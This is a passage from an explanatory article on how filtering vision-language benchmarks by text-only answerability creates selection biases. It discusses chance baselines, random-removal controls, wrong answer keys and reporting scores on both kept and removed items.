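A model's confidence can help identify lucky guesses without repeated tries. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) counts a correct answer given without the image as luck if the model gave every option a probability below 65%. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly answered a question about the date of the vernal equinox, but gave each of the four options a probability between 21% and 28%. The cutoff is crude, since it also counts a correct answer with a probability of 60% as luck, even though that is well above chance. A confident answer can also be a guess from what is typical, as with the white toilet.

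Real models' guesses are not independent. If every model had the same prior, a pool of any size would remove only a quarter of the items that need the image. Based on the counts reported by Asadi and colleagues, the overlap seems to vary between benchmarks. If the three models' successes had been independent, their text-only accuracies imply that B-Clean would have left 21% of MicroVQA and 18% of MedXpertQA-MM. It actually left 23% and 26%, so the models' successes overlapped clearly on MedXpertQA-MM but hardly at all on MicroVQA.

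Filtering by overlap keeps more items but creates a different bias. The remaining items are the ones on which the shared prior is wrong, so any model with that prior is at a disadvantage, even if it wasn't used for the filtering.

Agreement between two models can also look stronger than it is, because some of it is expected by chance. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) selected training questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also failed on 85% of them without the visual input, and the team took this as confirmation that the questions require visual input. But a model guessing at random would get 75% of four-option questions wrong.

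### Why a text-only score below chance is not a success

In the worked example, A's text-only score fell to 0% only because the designer had removed every item A got right. A model without any useful information should score 25%, so A's 0% does not show that the cleaning worked perfectly. B's 25% is the informative result.

*ChartAttack* (2026) shows how large such a selection effect can be. Three models averaged 63.4% on questions about ordinary charts and 53.0% on misleading versions of the same charts, a drop of 10.4 points. The researchers then kept only the items that the models, by majority vote, answered correctly on the ordinary chart but were misled on by the misleading version. On the 18% of items that remained, the same models scored 84.3% and 13.2%, a drop of 71.1 points. The misleading charts lowered accuracy even before the selection, but most of the 71.1-point drop came from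 choosing items by the models' own answers.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool particular models. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance. They therefore advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the models used to make it.

A score below chance also means the filter has left a new clue. If A learned to reject its first guess on items it couldn't see, it would choose among the three other options and get 100 of those 300 items right. Its score would rise from 50% to 66.7% without any improvement in its vision.

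A fair test needs models that were not used to filter the benchmark. They should come from different families than the filtering models, because related models may share the same priors, and they should be at least as capable as the models that the benchmark will evaluate. On 600 four-option items, random guessing would usually score between 21.5% and 28.5%, so if one of these models scores 35% without images, that is evidence that usable clues remain.

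The test also needs a control that removes items at random, ideally repeated many times. In the worked example, random removal leaves B's vision-blind gap at 30 points, so the increase to 37.5 comes from the choice of items. The same kind of control showed that the hand-written filters used to create VSI-Bench-Debiased did better than random removal.

Comparing a filter with random removal can't show why the choice of items mattered, because a filter that removes easy items will also change scores and rankings, even if those items needed the image. For the MMLU questions, Li also drew random subsets that matched the surviving questions on subject, estimated difficulty and the distribution of correct answers. Among 1,191 pairs of systems unrelated to the filter models, 113 changed order on the surviving questions. Ordinary random subsets produced 6 to 19 changes and the matched subsets produced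 46 to 63, so the matched features probably explained part of the effect. For a vision-language benchmark, designers could match items on how often models not used in the filter answer them correctly with the images.

### Other checks on the remaining items

Removing items can change what a benchmark tests. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, seeing the image raised models' accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. A cleaned set with a larger share of items from the high-gain domains would show a larger average gain even if no domain had improved. Designers should compare each question type separately, and can then average the results using the original proportions. This works poorly when few items of a type remain. VSI-Bench-Debiased has only 54 medium-difficulty direction questions, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 13 points.

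The image-only test also needs repeating, because filtering can raise the share of items that don't need the question. Suppose that 100 of the 800 items that need the image in the worked example can be answered from the image and options alone. They make up 10% of the original benchmark. Filtering with A removes a quarter of them, as it does with the other items that need the image, but the remaining 75 make up 12.5% of the smaller set. Madaan and colleagues recommend reporting text-only, image-only and random baselines alongside the normal score.

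Filtering tends to raise the share of items with a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong on an item that models can answer from the text, their correct answers count as wrong and the filter keeps the item. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of both kinds of item in the example, or 20 items. If the designer removes every item that any of eight independent guessers gets right, about 84 items remain and about 6 of them have a wrong key, so the error rate rises from 2% to nearly 7%.

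Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left items on which the original annotators agreed less. These could be errors, ambiguous questions or hard ones. In a check for faulty items, the DatologyAI Team rejected 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, which had already passed a text-only filter. They acknowledge that their AI judge may have rejected some valid specialist questions. People should therefore check a random sample of both the kept and the removed items.

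Confidence intervals are necessary because the cleaned set is smaller, but they don't detect selection effects. In the worked example, B leads A by 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18 if the two models' correct answers are unrelated. The lead is statistically significant, but the filter created it. The interval only measures how much the result might vary with another sample of items selected the same way.

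Ranking stability is a weak criterion. The DatologyAI Team found that even random subsets soon reproduced the original ranking of their 27 models, because the gaps between strong and weak models were large. SRCoD's ranking test has the same limitation because it also included models of very different ability. If text-answerable items had distorted the original ranking, a good filter should change it. But a change isn't evidence of improvement either, as the tie between A and B shows. A more useful check is whether models with similar scores keep their order, and whether any model that changes place was in the filter pool or is related to one that was.

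Finally, designers need to repeat the text-only test as models improve. When designers built Video-MME, a set of general questions about videos, they tried to remove those that a leading model could answer without the video. The table shows the text-only scores, in percent, that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues later reported for Video-MME and two sets of academic questions about videos.

| Model | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
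|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

As with MMMU-Pro, some of the rise may come from training on the questions. Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably enter training data, and recommend private or regularly updated ones. But each round of filtering produces a different benchmark, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

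A new audit should also look for patterns that the cleaning introduced. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the Test-set Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased. They recommend keeping all questions about the same scene in one fold. On the original VSI-Bench, this lowered the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, so part of the higher score came from training on other questions about the same scenes.

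### Should a benchmark remove the effect of priors?

Using priors is often rational. Suppose 95% of bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow and 5% are brown, and a dim photograph provides evidence that favours brown by three to one. The odds still favour yellow by 95 to 15, so "yellow" will be right about 86% of the time. A person would reason the same way. If a filter removed all the yellow bananas because models could guess their colour, this sensible answer would always be wrong for the bananas that remained.

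A benchmark without typical cases is also unrepresentative of real use. If most toilets in real photographs are white, accuracy on a set with few white toilets is a poor estimate of how often a model will be right in practice. Phang and colleagues make the related point that filtered datasets must still reflect the ability being tested and cover it broadly.

Brown and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant to measure visual understanding should isolate vision. Opticians use charts of unrelated letters for the same reason, since a patient could guess the end of a familiar word. Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut any pattern that makes the image redundant, whether it comes from general knowledge or from a quirk of the dataset.

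Priors can also hide a difference in vision. Suppose model C perceives only 40% of the 800 items that need the image, compared with 50% for A and B, but its prior is right on half of the rest. C gets 200 + 320 + 240 = 760 items right, or 76%, and beats both despite its worse vision. That result is fair if the benchmark is meant to predict how often the models will be right on similar questions, but misleading if it is meant to show which model sees best.

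Removing the 200 text-answerable items wouldn't correct this, because C would still lead by 70% to 62.5%. Removing every item that C's prior answers correctly would reward models for avoiding the usual answer. In a test of vision, the prior should be uninformative, not systematically wrong. Pairing images that have different answers to the same question comes closer to this. If every model's prior were right only 25% of the time on the items that need the image, A and B would score 62.5% on them and C would score 55%.

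The best compromise is to report scores on both sets. Brown and colleagues leave it to the designer whether to change a biased question or accept the bias, and they released VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement. Publishing the removed items too lets readers see where a difference between models comes from. If a filter removes a share W of the items, then, as Li points out:

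difference on the full set = (1 − W) × difference on the kept items + W × difference on the removed items

In the worked example, A is 12.5 points behind B on the kept items. On the 400 removed items, A scores 100% and B scores 81.25%, so A is 18.75 points ahead. With W at 0.4, the difference on the full benchmark is 0.6 × (−12.5) + 0.4 × 18.75, which is zero. A reader who saw only the kept items would conclude that B had better vision. A's larger lead on the removed items is a sign that the filter may have created B's lead. Li also recommends publishing which models were in the pool, how they are related to other models, the removal rule and each model's answer to every item.

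Zhang, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text. With 16 frames per video, this raised the model's average score on three benchmarks from 54.6% to 56.8% on all questions, and from 42.9% to 45.2% on those that need the video. The gains are nearly equal, so the improvement didn't come only from questions that models can answer without the video.
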